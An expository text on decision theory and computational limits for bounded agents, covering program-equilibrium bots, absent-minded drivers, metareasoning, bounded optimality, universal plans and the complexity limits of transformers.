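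FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everybody, so it gets 3 when it could get 5. PrudentBot fixes this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. This second proof may use an extra axiom stating that arithmetic is consistent. Without the axiom, PrudentBot couldn't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, since this requires showing that arithmetic has no proof of a falsehood. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

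All four programs are modal agents, whose choices depend only on whether certain statements about the opponent's behaviour are provable. An algorithm can compute who cooperates with whom for them without searching for proofs. In round 0 it treats every statement as provable. In each later round, it treats a statement as provable if that statement held in all earlier rounds. The agents' choices eventually stop changing, and these final choices are the ones they really make.

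| Round | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 2 and later | cooperates | defects | defects |

PrudentBot takes one round longer because statements that use the extra axiom hold automatically in round 0. Each statement can change only once, from provable to unprovable, so with $N$ statements the calculation settles within about $N + 1$ rounds. This makes prediction tractable for anyone who knows the agents' logical formulas, although no program can always extract such a formula from arbitrary code.

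Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which PrudentBot might be the best modal agent but found none. For any two modal agents that behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. There is also a family of FairBot variants in which each successive variant requires stronger axioms before it cooperates. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot reaches mutual cooperation with at most finitely many of these variants.

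These agents search through all proofs, which no computer can do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers FairBots that search only proofs of up to $k$ characters. Two of these FairBots cooperate with each other if $k$ is large enough, although one would expect both to reach the limit without finding a proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and none of them gave the right answer with a valid argument.

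The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It works because a proof about all values of $k$ can be applied to a particular value with about $\log k$ extra characters, which is far fewer than $k$. The theorem extends to pairs of quite different programs, provided that each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and that each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

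A bounded FairBot always finishes, but a naive search would take too long to be practical, because an alphabet of 64 symbols gives about $10^{180}$ texts of 100 characters. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most $k$ characters is NP-complete if $k$ counts towards the length of the input. A good theorem prover might find a proof of cooperation quickly, since the proof's structure is known, but FairBot must also handle opponents for which no such proof exists. Barasz and colleagues also stress how artificial it is to assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

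### Agents that forget

An agent that forgets has to coordinate with itself at other times, much as a player coordinates with a copy. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absent-minded driver, from 1997, passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether one has already gone by. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the expected payoff is

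$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Randomising is never necessary for an agent that remembers everything, but here it beats every fixed rule.

At an exit, the driver can reconsider in two ways. A causal driver asks what would happen if only the present choice changed. Every trip reaches the first exit, and a share $p$ of trips reach the second, so the driver weights being at the first or second exit in the ratio $1 : p$. With these weights, continuing is worth $(4 - 3p) + p = 4 - 2p$ and exiting is worth $4p$. The two are equal under the best plan, $p = 2/3$, so the driver has no reason to deviate from it. An evidential driver assumes that any new choice of $p$ would apply at both exits, and so maximises $4p - 3p^2$ directly.

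The two approaches can also give different results. Suppose an agent meets the same situation twice, without remembering the first time, and gets 2 for choosing A both times, 1 for choosing B both times and 0 for choosing one of each. If its plan is always to choose B, changing a single choice would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. The plan is therefore a causal equilibrium, even though always choosing A would double its payoff, but it isn't an evidential equilibrium.

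In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) determine how hard it is to find these plans when the input is the full game tree. As with the driver, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions, and any polynomial can be the expected payoff of some such game. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximising a polynomial.

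| What the program has to find | Complexity |
|---|---|
| The best plan, if the agent remembers everything | Polynomial time |
| The best plan, if it can forget | NP-hard |
| An evidential equilibrium | NP-hard |
| A causal equilibrium, to high precision | CLS-complete |

Finding the best plan is NP-hard even if the agent never makes more than a few choices and can't tell them apart. In such a game, an evidential equilibrium is a best plan, so finding one is just as hard. The best plan can also involve irrational probabilities, so a program can't always write it down exactly.

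A causal equilibrium is easier to find because it only has to be a point where no small change in the probabilities raises the payoff to first order. CLS is the class of problems of finding such a point, where local search stops. It lies inside PPAD, so these problems, like the search for Nash equilibria, are unlikely to be NP-hard, but nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them. Repeatedly adjusting the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff finds a causal equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Finding the best causal equilibrium is again NP-hard.

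The same group has since extended both the theory and the experiments. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) covers games with several forgetful players, which may have no Nash equilibrium. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that even approximating the best plan's value is hard. For any fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1/8, it is NP-complete to distinguish games where some plan reaches a target value from games where every plan misses it by at least $\varepsilon$.

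They also built 61 test problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan solved only the tiny ones. Regret matching, which picks actions in proportion to their regret so far, found causal equilibria much faster than gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude, and its plans were at least as good.

Newcomb's problem itself can take this form. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program, and the agent can't tell whether it is in this test run or in front of the real boxes. If the agent cares only about the real money, taking one box adds \$1 million if it is in the test run, while taking both adds \$1,000 if it is in front of the real boxes. Even an agent that follows causal decision theory therefore takes one box.

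### Learning by trial and error

A program could also learn from rewards instead of using one of these theories. Value-based reinforcement learning estimates the average reward from each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. In 2021, James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied such learners in environments that react to the learner's policy as well as its actions.

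Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem many times and takes one box with probability $p$. The predictor knows $p$ but not the next choice, and fills the opaque box with probability $p$. Taking one box then yields \$$1{,}000{,}000p$ on average, and taking both yields \$1,000 more. If the learner's policy converges, its estimates of the two payoffs will reflect this difference, so it can converge only to taking both boxes. It then earns about \$1,000 a round, although a policy of always taking one box would earn \$1,000,000.

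Bell and colleagues prove the general version: a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if it uses only actions that are best given how the environment responds to the policy. In some environments no optimal policy is ratifiable, so the learner can't converge to an optimal policy. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some cases the learner normally can't converge to any policy. So a programmer who trains an agent this way has in effect chosen something close to causal decision theory, perhaps without meaning to.

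### Missing computation and missing definitions

Benson-Tilsen, in *Desiderata for decision theory*, lists what a theory of decision-making for programs should deliver and notes the progress on each item. For some items, the goal is reasonably clear and the difficulty is computing it. One is that an agent should do as well as any other on every fair problem. No single program can do this, though several kinds of agent meet weaker versions of the goal. Another is that an agent should do well on problems that are fair except that they penalize computing time. Benson-Tilsen considers this mostly open but expects progress, because researchers can borrow standards of optimality from neighbouring fields.

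For other problems, nobody can yet state what the program should compute. An agent should act as though it controls every part of the world that runs or reasons about its program, but UDT doesn't specify how, and Benson-Tilsen regards this as a key open problem. A halting oracle would let the proof-searching agent run, but it wouldn't determine what would have happened if a program had returned an output it provably doesn't return.

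It is also unclear how an agent could be updateless about mathematics. Suppose a distant digit of π replaces the coin in Dai's example. An agent that has computed the digit is supposed to follow the policy it would have chosen beforehand, but its earlier self had less computing power and was a worse judge of policies. Copies of one agent running on machines of different speeds have the same difficulty coordinating.

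Two of the requirements conflict. An agent should avoid the five-and-ten problem, in which it never corrects a false belief about an action because it never tries that action. The usual remedy is to try every action occasionally, but an agent should also never take an action that might be catastrophic just to find out what happens. A reliable advance calculation of the information's value would resolve the conflict, but the calculation may rest on the same faulty beliefs that the experiment was meant to correct.

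## Deciding how long to think

The natural way to build the theory Savage wanted is to treat each computation as an action that uses resources such as time, and to maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by using them. An agent with an NP-hard problem would then work on it only as long as the likely improvement in its solution was worth the time.

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a simpler rule, satisficing, in 1955. The agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Suppose flats are spread evenly in value between 0 and 100, and each viewing costs 2. A buyer with an aspiration level of 80 views five flats on average and ends up with one worth about 90, for a net value of 80. With a level of 95, the buyer gets a flat worth about 97.5 but views twenty on average, and the net value falls to 57.5. The best level is 80.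 A buyer who has found a flat worth exactly 80 has a 0.2 chance of finding a better one at the next viewing, and it would be better by 10 on average. The expected gain is therefore 2, the same as the cost of the viewing.

To work out that level, the buyer has to know how the values are distributed. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, objects that choosing suitable aspiration levels for a complicated task may be no simpler than the original decision problem.

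In 1971, I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality. Type I is ordinary maximisation of expected utility, and type II is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". For example, a type II chess program would examine whichever positions led it to the best move it could find before its time ran out.

### What a computation is worth

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth 0 or 18 with equal chance. If the agent has to choose without further thought, it should take A, since B is worth only 9 on average. If a calculation would reveal B's value, the agent could take B when it is worth 18 and A otherwise, for an average of 14. The calculation is therefore worth doing if the time and computation it uses are worth less than 4. If A were worth 18 or more, the same calculation would have no value, because no result could change the choice.

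In general, let $u(a)$ be the agent's present estimate of the utility of action $a$, and $u_c(a)$ its estimate after computation $c$. If the agent acts straight after $c$, the net value of the computation is

$$E\Big[\max_a u_c(a)\Big] - \max_a u(a) - \text{cost}(c).$$

Ronald Howard developed a theory of this kind for the value of information in 1966. *Selecting Computations* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2014) reports that James Matheson saw in 1968 that the theory could also cover computation, and that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later used it to control a program's search in the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

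The two kinds of value can differ greatly. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes a valuable secret number in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so the usual calculation gives them no value. But at one attempt per second, an agent who knows them needs at most about 12 days to open the safe, instead of about 35,000 years.

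An agent that is penalized for computation still needs probabilities about mathematics. Halpern and colleagues consider an agent that gets \$1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses \$1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets \$1 for passing. For any particular number, the best program prints the right answer without calculating. The agent can't choose this program because it doesn't know which answer is right. Halpern and colleagues therefore allow the agent to give positive probability to mathematically impossible states, such as one in which 91 is prime. This makes the problem well defined, but it leaves open where sensible probabilities for such states come from, since a logical inductor supplies them only in the long run.

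### Choosing among computations

An agent can usually choose among many computations, and the result of one affects which it should do next. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes this problem as a Markov decision process whose states are the agent's beliefs. Each computation changes the agent's beliefs and reduces its reward, and a separate action stops the thinking and takes the option that currently looks best. The exact value of a computation assumes that the agent will continue optimally afterwards, so finding it requires planning over future computations. Researchers call this kind of planning metareasoning.

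*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proves that even simple versions of the problem are hard. In one, a newspaper must divide its computing time among the delivery routes of three cities, knowing exactly how much each extra hour would save in each city. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, saving 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, saving 4.

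This problem is NP-complete. The proof encodes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. Each item becomes a task whose algorithm makes no progress for a time proportional to the item's weight, and then improves by the item's value. The proof relies on numbers with many digits, because when there are few time steps, a program can solve the problem quickly by filling in a table of the best total improvement for each amount of time. The problem could also be solved in polynomial time if every algorithm had diminishing returns from the start, but many algorithms have a set-up phase that produces nothing.

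Deciding which option to evaluate first is also NP-hard, even if the agent can evaluate each option only once and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. If the agent must choose a series of tests to identify the state of the world, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as planning in a POMDP with a deadline. These results apply to computations as well as physical tests.

Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, studies an agent that can either keep planning or follow its current plan while the world changes, such as a Mars rover facing a sandstorm. Lin proves that deciding when to plan takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning algorithm to the end. This is consistent with the NP-hardness results, because Lin's input lists every state of the world and the proof also lists every stage of the planning algorithm. However, the proof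 obtains the list of stages by running the algorithm until it finishes, so the rover would already have its plan before it could decide whether to compute it.

Metareasoning also takes time, so an agent that accounts for all the time it uses must decide how long to spend on metareasoning, and then how long to spend on that decision. In 1967, Ian Hacking suggested that the time needed shrinks at each level until the agent can ignore it. In his example, a gambler must bet on which of two products of five-digit binary numbers is larger, and first decides whether to do the multiplications. Tash replies that the rule for making this decision seems more complicated than either multiplying or guessing, and that choosing a good rule is harder still.

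### Estimates that look one step ahead

In practice, Russell and Wefald valued each computation as if the agent would act immediately after it, as in the formula above. This myopic estimate takes little computation, and the agent can repeat it after every step. Lin's version did well in several simulated problems, particularly where an agent could gain a lot by choosing when to think.

A myopic estimate fails when two computations are useful only together. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot in front of a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. The wrong manoeuvre destroys the robot, so it should walk away unless it is certain what the gap is. It has three tests:

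| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the robot inside a building? | Staircase | Any of the three |
| Does a dropped object make a sound? | Staircase or hole | Hole or canyon |
| Can the robot walk around the gap? | Staircase or hole | Any of the three |

When the true state allows either answer to a test, both are equally likely. If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is in a building. This test identifies a staircase half the time, so its expected value is 1/3. Dropping an object is never enough to decide by itself, so its myopic value (its value as the only test) is zero. But if the robot has time for two different tests, it should drop the object first. If it hears a sound, it should then check whether it is in a building. If not, it should try to walk around the gap. This plan has an expected value of 5/12, while starting with either of the other tests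 gives at most 1/3.

Repeating the estimate doesn't help here, because the robot has already wasted its first test. In other problems, a myopic agent stops thinking because no single computation seems worth the time it takes.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), argue that the mistake is to optimise individual acts or individual chains of thought. A designer controls neither of these directly, only the program that produces them. A program that searches for the ideal chess move may find it, but perhaps $10^{50}$ times too late. They therefore define a bounded-optimal program for a machine $M$ and a class of environments $\mathbf{E}$ as

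$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run, and $V$ is the expected utility of what happens when $M$ runs program $l$. Every delay counts, because the world carries on while the program is running. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one of them has the highest expected score in tournament chess. So unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality is a standard that some program on the machine always meets.

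Their worked example is a machine that sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes. It has several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the next letter always arrives after a fixed time, the best program runs the most accurate network that finishes by then. If the program's score instead falls by a constant $c$ for each unit of time it takes, the best program runs the network with the highest $q - ct$, where $q$ is the network's accuracy and $t$ its running time.

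If letters arrive at random, running several networks in turn can be better than running one. Suppose one network takes 2 seconds and is right 40 per cent of the time, another takes 5 seconds and is right 70 per cent of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slower network alone finishes before the next letter arrives with probability 0.5, so the machine sorts 35 per cent of letters correctly. If the machine runs the faster network first and then the slower one, it has only the faster network's answer with probability 0.5 and both answers with probability 0.3. Using the slower network's answer when it has both, it sorts 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 41 per cent correctly.

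Forty networks give about $10^{12}$ sequences to consider, even after ordering them by accuracy. But a method like the Bellman equation finds the best sequence in time proportional to $n^2L$, where $n$ is the number of networks and $L$ is their total running time. For networks that take from 1 to 40 time units, that is about 1.3 million steps. In Russell and Subramanian's simulations, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware, when letters arrived at the rate that suited both.

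This proves bounded optimality, but only for a very restricted class of programs. The sorter can only run complete networks from a fixed list, and each letter is a separate problem. The loss is still small if the designer trains the networks instead of being given the best ones. For example, if each network is within 0.01 of the best for its running time, and the designer's estimate of its accuracy is off by at most 0.005, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.02.

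### A weaker standard and doubling time budgets

For larger problems, Russell and Subramanian use a looser definition that ignores constant factors in speed, as complexity theory does. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if some constants $k$ and $n_0$ satisfy

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$. Here $V^*$ is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine running $k$ times as fast. In other words, the program needs only a faster machine to match any rival on hard enough problems.

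This relaxation lets one program handle deadlines that the designer doesn't know. The program runs the best procedure for a budget of one second, then for two seconds, four, eight, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. If the deadline is five seconds, then once the program finishes the eight-second run, its answer is at least as good as that of any procedure designed for five seconds. The four runs take 15 seconds in total, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. In general, for a deadline of $T$, the budgets up to and including the first one that is at least $T$ add up to less than $4T$, so a machine four times as fast always finishes these runs before the deadline.

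The program still needs a stopping condition. If there is a deadline, a signal when it arrives is enough. If delay instead lowers the value of an answer at a steady rate, someone must specify how good an answer the program should wait for, which is Simon's aspiration level. The constant $k$ can also be large when the component procedures are themselves only asymptotically optimal. As with the new 3-SAT algorithm, an asymptotic guarantee may mean little for problems of realistic size.

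### Who finds the program

The definition of bounded optimality doesn't count the search for the agent's program as part of the agent's computation. The designer does that search, and Tash objects that the theory merely shifts the burden from the agent to the designer. Finding the best speed-chess program for a given computer can be as intractable as finding the ideal strategy. For the eight-megabyte machine, the number of candidate programs has about 20 million digits.

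Shifting computation to the designer can still be useful, because a designer can use a larger computer and take longer than the agent could, and the computing time is spread over every decision the agent later makes. A month of computation adds about a quarter of a second per letter for a machine that later sorts ten million letters. But a designer can't get around the hardness theorems this way. A program prepared for one problem size is a form of precomputed advice, and several of the earlier theorems hold even for programs with such advice. The best program for a machine will still make mistakes on some problems.

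### Games in which thinking costs money

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extends the idea to several agents. Each player chooses a Turing machine, and the player's utility depends on the actions taken and the complexity of the computations, such as their running time.

With these costs, Nash's theorem no longer holds. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and that a deterministic program costs 1 while one that randomises costs 2. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move earns at least as much as randomising and costs less, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one can do better by switching to the move that beats the other's, so no equilibrium exists. If both randomise evenly, each could gain 1 by switching to a fixed move. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), an earlier version of the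 work, notes that approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a given amount by switching, always exist if that amount is large enough. Halpern and Pass prove that exact equilibria exist under certain natural conditions, such as free randomisation.

Deducting computation from players' payoffs can also create equilibria. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated 100 times, standard theory predicts that both players always defect, because they will defect in the last round, so also in the one before, and so on. Suppose instead that both players start by cooperating and then copy each other's previous move. With the earlier payoffs, a player can gain at most 2 by deviating, and only by defecting in the final round, which requires a program that counts rounds. If the memory for counting lowers a player's payoff by more than 2, neither player has a reason to deviate, and they cooperate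 throughout.

An agent that must spend effort on each piece of evidence will also depart predictably from ideal Bayesian updating. Halpern and colleagues show that such an agent stops reading once further signals aren't worth the effort, so early evidence counts for more. Suppose signals are right 80 per cent of the time, and agents stop once they are at least 94 per cent sure of either answer. The signals are yes, yes, no, no, no. An agent that starts out 50 per cent sure of "yes" is 94 per cent sure after two signals and ignores the rest. One that starts at 20 per cent reads all five and ends up 94 per cent sure of "no". If the first agent had read all five, it too would have thought "no" more likely.

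These models assume that players already know how each machine performs and which is best. Halpern and Pass say that they don't penalize players for finding this out, although a modeller can add a penalty for switching away from a recommended strategy.

### Paying for information

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, replace the details of a machine with a single number. The agent starts with a distribution $Q$ over options, which represents its habits or prior knowledge, and deliberation changes it to a distribution $P$. The agent chooses $P$ to maximise the "free energy", a term from physics:

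$$F[P] = \sum_x P(x)\,U(x) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far $P$ has moved from $Q$, and $1/\alpha$ is the penalty for each unit of movement. The solution is to choose each option with probability proportional to $Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}$. If two equally habitual options have utilities of 10 and 9, the agent picks the better one 50 per cent of the time when $\alpha = 0$, 73 per cent when $\alpha = 1$ and 99 per cent when $\alpha = 5$.

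The logarithm comes from a model of search. An agent draws options at random until one falls in a target set that contains a share $p$ of them, which takes $1/p$ draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require the measure of search effort to depend continuously on $p$, to rise as $p$ falls, and to add up when the agent narrows the options in stages. Only $-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log p$ meets these conditions.

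To produce the required probabilities, the agent draws options from $Q$ and accepts each with a probability that rises with its utility. Ortega and colleagues tested this on a million policies, with utilities equal to the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 10$, the agent on average examines about 19 policies and gets a utility of about 0.89, compared with 0.33 for a random choice. These figures would be the same for a trillion policies with the same spread of utilities.

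The result depends on good options being common. If only one option in a million is good, the agent must examine about a million to find it reliably, so the method doesn't make it easier to find a formula's only satisfying assignment. The penalty for computation also understates this work for an ordinary computer. Finding one option in a million takes a thousand times as many draws as finding one in a thousand, but the penalty only doubles.

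### Whether the ideal has only moved up a level

Ortega and colleagues describe the regress as follows. If maximising $U$ is too hard, a metareasoner maximises $U - C$, where $C$ is the cost of thinking. But $U - C$ is just another utility function, and maximising it is usually harder. In their answer, the agent works on $U$ until something interrupts it and never tries to maximise $U - C$. An outside observer can describe the result as a compromise between utility and cost.

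Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, gives a more general reply of this type. The value of a program $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi),$$

its performance minus the cost of the resources it uses. This is a standard for someone assessing the agent from outside, and the agent is under no obligation to calculate it. If calculating costs more than it gains, the standard itself favours a program that acts without calculating. Satisficing fits in as a special case, in which all programs that reach the aspiration level count as equally good. Icard also allows a simpler version that ignores differences in cost and just excludes programs that need too many resources, much as Camara does by requiring choices to be tractable.

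This reply stops the regress, because the agent doesn't have to justify its method of thinking before it starts, but it doesn't show how to find the best program. Icard acknowledges that finding it is often as hard as the original task, and that evolution and learning face the same obstacle. The standard also depends on which resources the assessor counts and how heavily it weighs each one, so a program that is best when memory is scarce may be poor when time is scarce.

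A programmer can still use the standard without finding the optimum, because $V$ also ranks imperfect programs. The programmer can estimate which of two programs has the higher value by running both in a realistic environment. Icard describes such experiments on how often an agent should reconsider its plans. In simple simulated worlds, even very simple rules turned out to be optimal. Training a neural network automates these comparisons over a very large set of programs, but may not find the best one.

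## Training a policy in advance

A designer can do much of an agent's thinking in advance by searching for a good program. Training a neural network is now the most successful way to do this. Training may take months on thousands of processors, but the finished network picks each action quickly, with a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could hold the answer to every decision problem the agent might meet, the agent would never have to solve a hard problem itself.

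### The debate about universal plans

AI researchers argued about this idea in 1989. Marcel Schoppers had proposed "universal plans", which list an action for every possible situation, so that the agent only has to look up its situation and act. Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that the table would be too large. If an agent has $n$ yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, the table has $2^n$ rows. With 300 sensors, the number Pollock used in his objection to universal plans, the table has 17 billion rows for every atom in the observable universe.

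The designer could try to compress the table into a circuit of simple logic gates, but Ginsberg showed by counting that most tables don't compress. Suppose the circuit only has to decide whether to act or wait. There are $2^{2^n}$ different tables, but at most

$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+1}$$

circuits with $g$ gates, because each gate has one of 16 types and each wire starts at a gate or a sensor. With 20 sensors there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ tables and fewer than $2^{306{,}000}$ circuits of 10,000 gates, so almost no table has a circuit that small. The number of gates a typical table needs grows exponentially with $n$. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, later lowered the estimate from $w$ gates to about $w/\log w$ for $w$ situations, but with 300 sensors this only divides it by 300.

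The same counting argument applies to neural networks. A trillion 16-bit weights hold $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, enough to store a yes-or-no answer for every combination of readings from 43 binary sensors.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count concerns arbitrary tables, and that the same argument would prove vision impossible, since an image has a huge number of possible pixel patterns. Real tasks have structure that a short program can exploit. Ginsberg's example of a hard case, stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake", has more than 362,880 starting positions. Chapman wrote Blockhead in one day, and it solves a version with 45 blocks and about $10^{56}$ positions using a decision circuit of 152 gates.

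Blockhead copies an existing stack from the bottom up, using a few movable markers. One marks the next block to copy, another marks a block elsewhere with the same letter, and a third finds the top of any pile on that block. The program moves the pile onto the table one block at a time, adds the matching block to the copy, and moves the first marker up. It needs no record of how the other blocks are arranged. The markers also serve as memory, so Blockhead can act differently in situations where its sensors give the same readings.

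The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which finds blocks by letter and keeps track of the markers. Ginsberg had already complained that another researcher's solution relied on sensors designed for this one problem. Chapman answered that all of Blockhead's visual operations are general-purpose except reading the letters.

Schoppers kept plans short by using variables. A rule such as "if any block $x$ is on top of the one you need, put $x$ on the table" covers every block. With $N$ blocks there are about $N^N$ situations, but the size of these plans grows only as $N^3$. For 45 blocks, there are about $10^{74}$ situations, while the plan size is about 91,000, ignoring constants.

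The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Ginsberg accepted that an agent can prepare for all reasonably likely situations. He also admitted that if the world had no regularities, the counting argument would rule out ordinary planning programs too, since a computer is also a collection of gates. It remained unclear whether a problem with simple, regular rules always has a short plan.

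### Small, fast plans that always work

Jonsson and Bäckström showed in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) that it very probably doesn't. They turned 3-SAT into a planning problem with regular rules. The agent can set each of $n$ variables once, to either true or false. It can tick off a clause when one of its terms is true, and its goal is to have all $8n^3$ possible clauses ticked. The starting position encodes a particular formula by having every clause ticked except the formula's own. The agent can reach the goal exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and it never needs more than $8n^3 + 2n$ steps.

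The rules and the goal are the same for every formula with $n$ variables, so one universal plan has to cover them all. If the plan had polynomial size and took polynomial time per step, a program could decide satisfiability by following it and checking whether it reached the goal. The plan would then be precomputed advice that makes NP problems tractable. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that such advice would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, an endless series of classes built on top of NP, to its second level, which hardly any researcher expects.

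A neural network of polynomial size is also a plan of this kind, with its weights as the advice. So if NP problems stay hard even with precomputed advice, no such network can solve every instance of them, however long it trains. Letting the network make random choices doesn't help, because a designer can store a set of random bits that works for every input of a given size. Some of the earlier hardness theorems for Bayesian networks also hold for programs with advice.

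Jonsson and Bäckström also proved that universal plans exist if we drop either limit. Without a limit on size, the plan can be a giant table arranged as a decision tree, which the agent can search quickly. Without a limit on time, it can be a short planning program that the agent runs again before every step. That program has to look for the shortest plan, or the agent may never reach its goal. Suppose the agent wants to switch on lamp $p$, and lamp $q$ is irrelevant. When $q$ is on, the program returns "switch $q$ off, then switch $p$ on", and when $q$ is off, it returns "switch $q$ on, then switch $p$ on". Either plan would work if the agent followed it to the end, but an agent that replans after every step will switch $q$ on and off forever.

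Bart Selman proved a related theorem in 1994. Even in a world of blocks, some goals have no small, fast universal plan that always finds the shortest sequence of moves, unless NP problems are tractable with advice. Blockhead doesn't contradict this, because it only has to finish the stack and can waste moves. Giving up optimality can therefore allow a shorter policy.

These results need a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability of P ≠ NP itself at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of ETH, then raised it to 96 in November 2026 after Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP.

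That theorem limits one form of advance preparation without any unproved assumption. Suppose $n$ workers each choose one of $n$ jobs at random, and worker $i$ chooses job $j$ with probability $a_{ij}$. The probability that every job gets a worker is

$$\sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all the ways of pairing workers with jobs. If two workers choose different jobs as their favourites, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the answer is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. With 20 workers the sum has $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ terms. This quantity is the permanent of the table. The new theorem shows that no polynomial-size circuit made only of additions and multiplications can compute it, even if the designer prepares a separate circuit for each $n$. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound on the circuit's size as $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$.

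The bound covers variable elimination, which only adds and multiplies until a final division, but not neural networks, because they can also compare numbers. The bound also grows slowly. If the hidden constant is one and logarithms are to base 2, it overtakes $n^3$ only when there are more than 130 million workers.

Like the earlier hardness theorems, these are compatible with a network that is right in 99.9 per cent of cases, or even in every case an agent actually meets. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) treats a proof of NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, and no longer as a reason to give up. Camara's choice trilemma implies that a fast policy that always earns a reasonable fraction of a risk-averse objective may still have to violate the expected utility axioms.

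The designer must also find the weights, and training may fail to find them even when a small network that works exists. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that even for a network of three threshold units, deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. As with satisfiability, this worst case hasn't stopped people from training much larger networks successfully.

### One pass and many written steps

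Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and passes it through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from other positions. A longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations that can run in sequence stays the same.

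Theorists have shown that when the numbers inside a transformer have about $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens, one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates that take majority votes. Such circuits can multiply and sort, but they probably can't follow a long chain of dependent steps. For example, suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and rearranges the cups many times. A person can easily follow the ball by remembering where it is after each move. No fixed transformer can find the ball in one pass for lists of moves of every length, unless two complexity classes that most researchers think are different turn out to be equal.

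The cup game's difficulty matters for inference because the game is a chain-shaped Bayesian network in which every probability is zero or one. Variable elimination handles such a chain by updating a small table once per move. One pass through a transformer has too few layers to do those updates in order.

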